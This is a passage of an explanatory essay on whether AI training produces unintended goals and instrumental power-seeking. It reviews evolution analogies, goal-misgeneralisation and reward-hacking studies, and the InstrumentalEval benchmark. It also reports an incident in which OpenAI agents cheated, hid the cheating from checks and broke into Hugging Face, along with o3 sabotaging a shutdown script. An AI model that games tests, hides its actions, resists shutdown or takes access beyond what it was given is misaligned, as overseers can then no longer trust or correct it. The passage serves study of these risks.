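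Other comparisons make a claim about motives, often without much support. Cotra's baby chimpanzee and lion cub are dangerous because of instincts they inherit from wild ancestors. Russell has said that building superintelligent AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. Wiener, who also used slavery as a comparison, thought it contradictory to want a slave who is both intelligent and completely obedient, and recalled the clever Greek slaves who must often have controlled their Roman masters. The masters' weakness carries over to AI quite well, since people who depend on a cleverer assistant may end up following its advice. But a Greek captive wanted freedom before he met his master, and an alien would also arrive with wants it already had, while an AI system has only the wants that its training gives it, though these might be dangerous too.

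The octopus analogy is the most modest of these, because it is about our ignorance of how future AI will behave. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Cotra, said that predicting the behavior of advanced AI is a little like predicting how octopuses will think before any exist, when you can study only sea snails. He treated sea snails as the ancestors of octopuses, though the two belong to separate branches of the molluscs. The analogy is a fair warning against assuming that future systems will resemble present ones. But octopuses evolved over hundreds of millions of years with nobody watching, whereas developers release new models every few months and can compare each with the last. The warning is strongest if progress suddenly speeds up.

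Octopuses are a useful corrective to analogies with chimpanzees. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had hardly any brain, so their intelligence evolved separately from ours. They solve puzzles and escape from tanks, but they mostly live alone and don't form troops with a leader. Someone who assumes that a clever creature must want to be in charge may be generalising from apes.

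### Fear, dominance and human writing

Animals have drives like fear and dominance because those drives helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Animals that ran from predators lived to have young, and in many species that live in groups, high-ranking animals got more food and more mates. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". A neural network has no such ancestors, so there is no reason to expect it to have these drives unless its training puts them there. Parents' drive to look after their babies also came from evolution, so nobody should count on an AI system to have a similar drive to look after people.

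An agent without animal drives can still be dangerous. It can have a reason to avoid shutdown without feeling fear, as the coffee robot does, and a reason to take control without any interest in status. But it would behave differently from a frightened animal, which struggles whether or not its survival is useful for anything. An agent that values survival only as a means has no reason to struggle once the job is done or a better machine has taken over. If a real system still resisted shutdown in those circumstances, that would suggest it had something more like an animal's drive, or a copy of one.

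A language model could pick up self-preserving behavior from human writing. To predict the next line of a novel or a ransom note, it has to learn something about how frightened, proud and vengeful people behave. Its training text also includes many stories in which machines refuse to be turned off. The model could then act out such a character without any evolutionary history and without working out that survival would serve a goal. The same text includes many people who keep promises and help strangers, so the model could equally act out a decent character, and developers train their models to do so.

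Yudkowsky has compared such a model to an unseen actress who is only playing the friendly character that users meet. The comparison is right that a model can play many parts, but it also assumes the disputed point that the model has plans of its own behind them. An actress has a life outside the theatre, but it isn't clear that a model has any motives apart from the tendencies that show up in the parts it plays.

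The results for o3 suggest that learning about human values from text isn't enough to make a model act on them. The model had read more about honesty than any person could, and could recognise its own cheating when METR asked. The people who tried the same tasks had a financial incentive to score as high as they could. METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did, though a few started their clocks late.

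## Does evolution show that training produces unintended goals?

A more influential comparison than the one with chimpanzees likens AI training to natural selection. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who mostly want things other than spreading their genes, such as good food and good company. Some writers conclude that training will also give AI systems goals that differ from the ones their developers rewarded.

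### From hunger to condoms

Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever increased genetic fitness.
2. It produced people who want food, sex and status, because getting these usually helped their ancestors leave more descendants.
3. People now have contraception and diet drinks, and they act on the same wants even when this lowers their fitness.
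4. AI training resembles natural selection, because both keep whatever scores well, whatever the reason for the score.
5. So training an AI on one objective may produce an agent that wants something else.

Nate Soares points out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that early humans couldn't have eaten in order to increase their genetic fitness, because they couldn't reason about it. Modern humans can reason about fitness, but they still invent condoms and would fight any attempt to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about genes.

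Soares, the president of MIRI, uses the comparison with evolution to support his forecast of a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will extend to many fields that its training didn't cover, but its good behaviour won't. He thinks abilities carry over because an AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, whereas nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones people prefer.

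Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes their example of sweeteners. A taste for sugar once led people to energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Similarly, if developers reward an AI when people express approval, the AI might, with enough power, drug people to make them express happiness.

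In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences could get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarises the argument as saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training shaped it. This doesn't imply that its wants will be harmful. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares add that very few of the goals an AI could acquire would leave people well off.

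### How much do people care about fitness?

One objection is that most people want children. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong essay, argues that humans are fairly well aligned with spreading their genes, and that their other wants may have helped, since curiosity and ambition led to industry, which led to a population explosion. One commenter replied that people today clearly have far fewer children than they could, and that nobody can measure whether people with a stronger urge to reproduce would have done worse.

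Yudkowsky and Soares give similar evidence in *A lot of people want kids*, another page on the book's website. They note that sperm banks have to pay donors, and that births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from between three and four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. They also expect that parents would gladly replace their children's DNA with some other molecule if it prevented all disease, which suggests that parents love their children rather than the genes.

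Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay $1 for a "shady superbeing" to arrange for a million children to be born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused, and at $10,000 only 30% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the offer to having 21,739 children, although a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so 43,000 would be closer. They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical and some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

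In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the claim that people don't maximise fitness from the claim that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would be a disaster. The first is uncontroversial. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described people as having many separate adaptations, such as those for finding food and choosing mates, rather than as fitness maximisers. The second claim is much harder to assess, because it isn't clear how badly humans have done by the standard of fitness. There are about eight billion people, more than there have ever been of any other ape, but birth rates are falling.

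Natural selection also has no intentions, so strictly speaking nobody's intentions went wrong. Selin Nugen, in *Darwin in the machine*, warns that evolutionary language in writing about AI can mislead the public about both subjects. But the argument can be made without mentioning intentions, because it requires only that a process selected organisms by one criterion and produced minds that pursue something else.

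### Which part of evolution is the training?

Whether the analogy is a warning depends on what corresponds to AI training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Deployment is the use of the system afterwards. There are at least two ways to match these to the human case:

| Human case | If natural selection is the training | If learning within a lifetime is the training |
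|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' choice of a training method |
| Genome | Weights | Learning rule and reward signals |
| Learning within a lifetime | What a system picks up while in use | Training |
| Modern life | Deployment in unfamiliar conditions | A new training run on different data |
| Use of contraception | A trained system pursues a mislearned goal | A newly trained system has learned different wants |

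In the middle column, humans are a system that did well in training and then went wrong in deployment. In the right-hand column, people who grow up today are new systems with new training, and nothing has gone wrong.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, defends the second reading in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because each person learns from their own surroundings from birth, and that runs on different data can be expected to produce different behavior. Steven Byrnes also objected, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), to treating natural selection as the counterpart of AI training. He expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, even if they use an automated search to adjust its settings.

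Selection also has very little direct control over what an adult wants. Pope calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. The genome is also small, at about 750 megabytes according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the genome, and training adjusts every weight directly. It would be very surprising if a genome could make every adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that AI training will fail to produce the intended goals.

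Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but find it worrying. They argue that a small genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way for evolution to make people seem like good friends was to make them good friends. An AI can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so training could make it seem friendly without making it care about anyone. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how training works, so we can't use the human case to check whether it is correct.

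The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a better reply to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*. He asked why it should be reassuring if a system's goals depend entirely on its data and training conditions. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods, and any of these changes could produce different goals. Pope found this objection baffling, since a system's goals have to come from its training somehow. Both have a point, because Pope removes a reason to expect training to fail without giving a reason to expect it to succeed.

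The two runs that Pope separates are also less distinct than they look. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and by 1965 about 6.5 million American women were taking it. Most of them had grown up without it, so they didn't need a new upbringing to use it in a way that lowered their fitness. Pope could correctly answer that adults never stop learning, but some AI systems may also keep learning after deployment.

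### What lifetime learning suggests instead

Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a much better comparison for training than evolution is. Brains and neural networks both learn by many small adjustments, from a mixture of prediction and reward, and learn a great deal from language.

This comparison is less alarming, though its results are also mixed. A child whose parents praise her for sharing toys might come to care about other children, about praise, or about looking generous while adults are in the room. Most children probably learn some of each. People also don't usually end up wanting reward for its own sake. Someone may know that cocaine would be intensely pleasurable and still have no wish to try it. So it can be good that a person's values differ from what their brain rewards.

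*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* adds that people can't choose what their own brains reward, and brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating, whereas AI developers choose what to reward in a model, as breeders do with dogs. Developers can also train a model to represent ideas such as human welfare, while a dog's genome contains no idea of what people want from a dog. But the essay doesn't treat friendliness as enough, because superintelligent dogs that loved having owners might replace humans with owners who played with them more.

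The analogies with natural selection, upbringing and breeding all allow that AI training could produce unintended goals, but they suggest different odds. The three processes differ mainly in how directly they shape the mind, who chooses the rewards, and whether anyone can check the results and try again. On all three points, AI training seems closer to upbringing or breeding than to natural selection.

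### When direct evidence is better

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues more generally that a comparison with evolution might have been part of a sensible guess about AI in 2005, but that researchers can now train AI systems and observe the results. By analogy, most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war that way, because even poor evidence about that war is better.

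Some arithmetic shows how little the human case may add. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that training processes in general tend to produce minds with other goals, and that if they do, humans were certain to turn out as they did. What you should conclude from the human case then depends on how likely this outcome was without any such tendency:

- If it was 20% likely, the human case raises your 50% to 83%.
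- If it was 95% likely, because a genome can't specify an adult's goals, your 50% rises only to 51%.

Pope thinks humans were almost certain not to pursue fitness consciously, whether or not training tends to produce unintended goals. Mowshowitz replied that if humans did pursue it consciously, everyone would have treated that as good news about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least slightly bad news. That follows, but the news is only very slightly bad if humans were never likely to do so.

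Soares also responds to the demand for direct evidence in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He imagines someone watching early humans and wondering whether they care about reproduction. Their many children don't settle the question, because they would have them whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that led to it. Similarly, a chatbot may be helpful because it cares about helping or because it wants something that went along with helping in training. He thinks unusual cases are more informative. For example, chatbots recommend sleep when asked what to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis, but in practice some encourage the user's delusions.

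Soares is right that ordinary good behaviour can't show which goal a system has. But rather than wait for unusual cases, researchers can train a system in an environment where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then test it in one where they lead to different behaviour and see which goal it pursues.

### Coins and keys

The best-known experiment of this kind uses *CoinRun*, a simple platform game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin, but the goals "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training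 levels equally well.

In another of their worlds, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents collected more keys than they could use. This resembles the story about sugar, because the agents kept pursuing keys even though keys had been useful only for opening chests.

These experiments avoid Pope's objection. The researchers didn't retrain the agents between the two sets of levels, so the same system behaved differently in new conditions. They also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This remedy works if developers know which two goals they need to separate, which is much harder with honesty than with a coin.

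*CoinRun* agents are very simple, and "go right" may be more a habit than a goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case with a language model. The model is trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. The reward therefore always goes to a correct answer, but the model learns to choose by position. Its written reasoning also diverges from the answer it selects, so someone who read only the reasoning could be misled about how the model chose.

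### What language models learn from flawed rewards

The results for more capable language models are stranger, and evolution would have been a poor guide to them. A model that developers accidentally rewarded for cheating may also start doing other harmful things that nobody rewarded. Misspecified and mislearned goals are easy to confuse here, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that writers often discuss them under overlapping names.

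*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an early case of such spreading, though the training used examples rather than rewards. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for the same kind of code for a security class. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would write such code, and not only how to write it.

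In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude scoring rule favours. The models then preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice. One of them, GPT-4.1, also talked about setting up a dictatorship.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of actual rewards on a model. They gave the model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early in a way that looked like success. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried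 to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model had learned something different from the same reward for the same behaviour, presumably because cheating with permission doesn't suggest a dishonest character. Natural selection has no equivalent, because no one could have told early humans what their taste for sugar was for.

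In all three studies, the researchers chose the examples or supplied the documents to make bad behaviour likely, so the figures don't measure how often it arises in ordinary training. The studies show that a narrow flaw in training can have wide effects, and that a small change in wording can prevent most of them.

Developers can also look for an unintended goal before they release a system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model documents about 52 supposed flaws in the programs that score AI answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained it to exploit most of the flaws, and it then exploited the remaining ones too, as if it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from these programs. Four teams who didn't know about this aim investigated the model, and three discovered it. The team that failed had no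 access to the model's weights or training data.

### What is left for the analogy

One case is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that humans are such a case. But *CoinRun* is a clearer one, since the researchers knew both candidate goals, used the same agent throughout and could repeat the test. One commenter on the essay said the real argument is that you can't tell from a good training score how a system achieved it, which can be explained without mentioning evolution. If so, evolution is one of several illustrations, but still a good one for someone who has never heard of a neural network.

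Humans used to be the only example of a mind that could understand what had shaped it and decline to adopt that as its goal. METR's results for o3 now provide similar evidence directly from an AI system, because o3 recognised that its plans went against the user's intentions.

The analogy matters most for forecasts about AI systems that become far more powerful than their makers, because there is no direct evidence about them. Humans are the only species whose abilities have grown that much, so Soares has no closer precedent. But Pope attributes that growth to humans passing on some of what they learn, whereas other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already pass on what people have learned by training models on human writing,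 so they can't get the same sudden gain by starting to do it. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but he sees no reason to expect their good behaviour to collapse at the same moment.

Researchers could test part of Soares's forecast on a small scale by training models of increasing ability on the same ambiguous reward and checking whether the more capable ones are more likely to learn the intended goal. They could then give each model new tools and knowledge and check whether it still pursues the same goal.

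## Do today's AI systems behave as the thought experiments say?

Researchers have seen language models try to copy themselves, hide what they have done and take access that nobody gave them, which resembles the paperclip story. But each of these behaviors can have a more ordinary explanation, such as that a user asked for it. Arepo considers instrumental convergence a sweeping prediction that people made before they had any evidence, and thinks few predictions of that kind have come true. To test the thesis fairly, we need to decide what results would support it before we look at them.

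### What would count as evidence

A model's action supports the thesis if it would help with many different goals, nobody asked for it or directly rewarded it, and models take it across different tasks. Suppose a user asks a model to book a flight, and it begins by giving itself access to the company's whole payment system. That access would be useful for many goals. But if the user told it to get any access it could, it was following instructions, and if its developers rewarded it for getting access, it may only be repeating what earned reward. If it does this only when booking flights, the booking software is probably the cause.

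The condition about reward is the hardest to check, because developers seldom publish exactly what they rewarded. Rewards can also be indirect, since a model rewarded for finishing tasks is in effect also rewarded for whatever helped it finish. A trained agent could discover this way that access is useful, so indirect reward doesn't count against the thesis. But it leaves open whether the model works out each time that access would help or takes it out of habit.

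### InstrumentalEval

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that looks for such steps in what language models write. Its 76 tasks fall into six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with people's wishes, and deception. The model responds to a written scenario, and a second language model judges whether the response contains this kind of reasoning. The instrumental rate is the share of tasks on which it does.

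The team expected models with a lot of direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, to have higher rates than models trained mainly on human ratings, and their first results fitted this. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. In one case, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself. This is the right sort of example because copies would be useful for many goals and the task didn't ask for them.

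The benchmark also tests only what a model writes. A model may describe how it would avoid shutdown because it is completing the story it was shown, or it may intend to avoid shutdown and not say so.

### One model at sixteen stages

Following a single model through its training is more informative. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this in October with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers publish saved versions from each stage. The model first learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a program checks its answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding and rewards the correct ones.

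The researchers gave 16 saved versions the same 76 tasks, with GPT-4o as the main judge. These are six of the results:

| Stage | Instrumental rate | Tasks out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 19 |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

The rate peaked early and then fell well below where it started, but it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily made models more inclined to seek power. More than half of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also partly noise, because the versions saved just before and after it scored 34.2% and 38.2%.

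The evidence for the fall is stronger. Compared with the version trained only by imitation, the final model stopped showing instrumental reasoning on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end of its training.

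The exact rates are less reliable than the direction. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. That is only slightly more than chance, because GPT-4o found instrumental reasoning in 46% of answers at that point, and a second judge that answered at random would have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, but two judges that each said yes to a random 12% of answers would agree on 79% of them.

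Another possible problem is that the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or word pieces. Reasoning models often think for longer than that. If the later versions were still working through the scenario when they reached the limit, the judges may have found less scheming because they saw less of the plan.

The researchers checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as openly harmful in tone, and noted which ones involved a good cause or treated people as obstacles. Together, these features explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall was unchanged after the researchers removed the effect of harmful wording.

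Even if the fall in instrumental behaviour were measured perfectly, it wouldn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis. A model rewarded by a program that checks its sums gains nothing by copying itself or evading shutdown, so there is no particular reason to expect this training to teach it to do either. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the training may instead narrow the model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that earn reward. Their study counts against the simpler idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour. The result might be quite different for a model trained on long tasks where extra access helps.

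### Simulations that run for a long time

*BioBlue* (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose, tested language models in simple simulations that required many decisions in a row, which gave the models more time to go wrong than writing a single answer would. In some simulations, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as an animal keeps its temperature or food intake within limits, and too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to balance two goods, where each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before.

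The models usually understood the task and did well at first. Then, in some runs, a model began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the rest. After that, it rarely recovered. This happened most often when there were several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose didn't think it was ordinary confusion, because the failures so consistently involved maximising one thing.

This behaviour resembles that of a paperclip maximiser, but the cause may be different. These models had followed a balanced goal for some time before they stopped, and their instructions had not changed. One possible explanation is that a language model tends to continue patterns in the text before it. After it has chosen "increase" many times, another "increase" becomes more likely, whether or not the target calls for it. Researchers could test this by giving a model an invented history of mixed decisions and checking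 whether the failure still appears.

Whatever the cause, the result matters for proposals to make AI safe by giving it bounded goals, because telling a model to stop at a target doesn't guarantee that it will. The robot that has to bring one cup of coffee has little reason to disable its off switch, but only if its goal really is to bring just one.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business. In early 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund it didn't pay and coordinated prices with competitors. Both actions helped its bank balance at other people's expense. But Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, so its behaviour is closer to Midas's wish than to a step nobody asked for.

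### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents got stuck on a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to improve their scores. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and what they wrote while reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). One of them was Ajeya Cotra, whose chimpanzee comparison Barnett had criticised.

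Cotra thinks the agents often acted for reasons that fit instrumental convergence. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, she said that the agents worked hard to improve their internet access and often described it as a general capability that might help the group. Many of the reasons they gave for the attack were just as vague, such as that they were exploring, helping the others, or might find something useful. By contrast, earlier models that cheated usually did something narrow, such as editing the tests that would grade their code.

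These steps meet the first condition because better access, more knowledge and more freedom to act would help with almost any goal. The agents were also instructed not to cheat. It is less clear whether the behaviour extends across tasks, because nearly all the evidence comes from one test. OpenAI reported that an agent given a biology task also broke out of its test environment. That task was impossible because it depended on a missing or broken tool, and the creators of the cybersecurity test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were also impossible. Cotra therefore suspects that the tasks' impossibility mattered more than their subject.

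This is what we would expect from the arithmetic of the off switch. An agent with a 99% chance of passing honestly can gain at most 1 percentage point from doing anything else. An agent with an impossible task has no chance unless it cheats, so a cheat that works one time in ten raises its chance by 10 percentage points. But some agents with solvable tasks also took part, so impossibility can't be the whole explanation.

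Some details closely resemble particular thought experiments. Within about four hours, the agents had a way to produce correct answers to any task in the test. They then spent days trying to hide their cheating from a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Passing a test is a bounded goal, but an agent that can't be sure it has passed may always find something more to do. Bostrom's machine, whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips, keeps working for a similar reason.

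According to Cotra, the agents also barely thought about humans, with hostility or otherwise, and the few times they considered telling someone what was happening, they decided against it. About 1,200 agents took part in the group's discussions. A company with that many people keeping a secret would probably have had a whistleblower, but these agents ran on the same or similar models and tended to make the same choice.

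The incident fits the paperclip story least well when it comes to survival. Some agents gave up or risked their own attempts so that others could learn something. One that thought it was bound to fail anyway wrote, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others refused when they thought the benefit to the group was too small. This behavior is consistent with survival as an instrumental goal, but it is unclear why an agent's final goal should include other agents' scores.

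The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that there is no evidence the agents resisted shutdown or cared about their existence beyond the task. He contrasts them with evolved creatures, whose drive to protect themselves carries over between situations. The attack ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in, and Boudry says that was the end of the matter. But agents running on a different model later found the first group's messages and continued some of the work at OpenAI, so a project can outlast the agents that began it even if none of them tries to survive.

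Other tests have found resistance to shutdown, though researchers disagree about what it means. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down before it finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then rewrote the instructions to say plainly that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. That suggests the model was trying to finish its assignment under conflicting orders. Russell's coffee robot also resists shutdown to finish its task, but clarifying its orders wouldn't stop it from resisting.

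### Had training already rewarded it?

On the rival reading, the agents were mostly repeating what had worked in training. Huckins (2026) reports in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI's investigation found the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. Fortune (2026) dates the activities leading up to the attack to May, two months earlier.

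Cotra accepts much of this. According to her account of OpenAI's report, the company deliberately trained agents to work together through an approved channel. Agents also used an unapproved channel during training, and reward may have reinforced that habit. In some training runs, reward also reinforced attempts to break out of the test environment. So several of the steps that look like instrumental convergence don't meet the condition that training must not have rewarded them.

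But she doesn't think reward can explain the whole plan. The agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face in training, and training hadn't given them time for projects that lasted days. She compares them to people, who have instincts from evolution, such as a liking for high-status company, and a general ability to plan, which someone can use to become a senator. On this view, training gave the agents habits and a general skill at getting things done, and they combined these in a way that nobody had rewarded.

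Training might also explain why the agents helped each other. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that earlier training may have given them a shared reward, so each did well when the others did. He compared them to relatives who share genes. If he is right, the sacrifices are neither surprising altruism nor evidence of convergence.

The agents pursued high scores even though this was a test and the results wouldn't change their training. Cotra argued that a model that tried hard only when it expected reward would be useless to customers, so its developers would start again until they had one that kept trying. If so, companies select for this persistence and can't simply remove it.

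The two readings lead to different predictions. If the agents were repeating rewarded habits, a model trained without those rewards should mostly stop at an impossible task, or fail in some simpler way. If they were working out what would serve a goal, such a model should invent other methods. Nobody can run this comparison on the original agents, because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues also concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, so their investigation can't establish what happened in training.

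The rewarded habits are fairly well documented, while the evidence for goal-directed reasoning is mainly what the agents wrote. Their detailed writing shows them comparing and revising plans, which is hard to explain as habit alone. The incident therefore gives the thesis some support, though less than it would if OpenAI had never rewarded any part of the behavior.

The economist Joshua Gans had doubted the paperclip scenario and argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that the outside investigators' analysis convinced him that such evidence now exists. That is a reasonable response to the claim that capable systems may do serious damage for a trivial goal. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would wipe people out, since these agents had no such plan and far too little power to carry one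 out.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many headlines said the agents had gone rogue. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that the word treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The word suggests that the agents had abandoned their assignment for a cause of their own, but they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes them as resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, which is less dramatic and more accurate. Calling the agents rogue can also draw attention away from the company that chose the rewards and ran the test.

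Some talk of goals may still be justified. Cotra argues that it would be silly to avoid the word "motive" for agents that study a grading program, form theories about it and prepare backup plans. The agents' talk of sacrifice and the collective came from human writing and isn't good evidence that they felt loyalty. But they seem to have chosen their actions to serve a goal, which is all that "agent" means here.

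In April, three months before the attack, Quanta Magazine treated stories of power-hungry AI as more revealing about people than about language models. The July agents showed no will to survive for its own sake, but they did take resources. Moody describes other incidents in which agents impersonated people, including a wiki's administrator. Real systems now resemble the AI in the stories more than they did in the spring, although their motives still differ.

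### Seeking power with no workable plan

According to the classic argument, an agent has no reason to resist shutdown if it expects to fail, which is somewhat reassuring while AI systems are weaker than the people who run them. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that this reassurance may be misplaced, because a model might seek power even when doing so serves no plan that could succeed.

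Taylor's argument, published in November, has two parts. First, a model can acquire a non-instrumental tendency to seek power. It might take on the character of a power-hungry machine from its training text, or reinforcement learning might reward taking control so often that the model does it for no further reason. Second, models have uneven abilities. They can be excellent at a contained task with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether that task contributes to a larger plan.

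Suppose a model has a two-stage plan to take over a company. It succeeds at the first stage, a break-in, nine times in ten, but has no chance at the second. A sensible agent would see that the plan can't work and not start, but a model that misjudges the second stage would go ahead. Nine times in ten it would break in, even though the takeover would always fail. Taylor concludes that this danger could arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends more attention to limiting the actions available to a model.

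This argument uses scenarios to illustrate what could happen, so it doesn't show how common such tendencies are. The Hugging Face agents are a partial example at best. They misjudged how much work their goal required, but they were pursuing good scores, and the access they took could plausibly have helped them get those.

Taylor's distinction affects how to read the evidence. Evidence that a model seeks power only when power helps it reach its goal supports the instrumental convergence thesis, but if the model seeks power with nothing to gain, something else is responsible. Researchers could tell which by removing the reason for a step and checking whether the model still takes it, as in the experiment with the key and the missing door. If the model stopped, it would be easier to deter from seeking power with a bounded goal or a better alternative, whereas a model that carried on would need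 different training.

### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky's scenario is older than the paperclip maximiser and involves a more respectable goal that seems harmless. As Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig tell it in their AI textbook, a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

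The scenario depends on how an agent with no other concerns values extra computing power. Suppose each unit of computing has an independent 1% chance of producing a proof. With 100 units, the chance of success is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A mathematician with a budget would eventually stop buying computers because the money could do more good elsewhere. A machine whose only goal is the proof has no other use for its resources, so even a tiny improvement in its chances justifies more computing. If the hypothesis turned out to be impossible to prove or disprove, the machine might never stop adding more.

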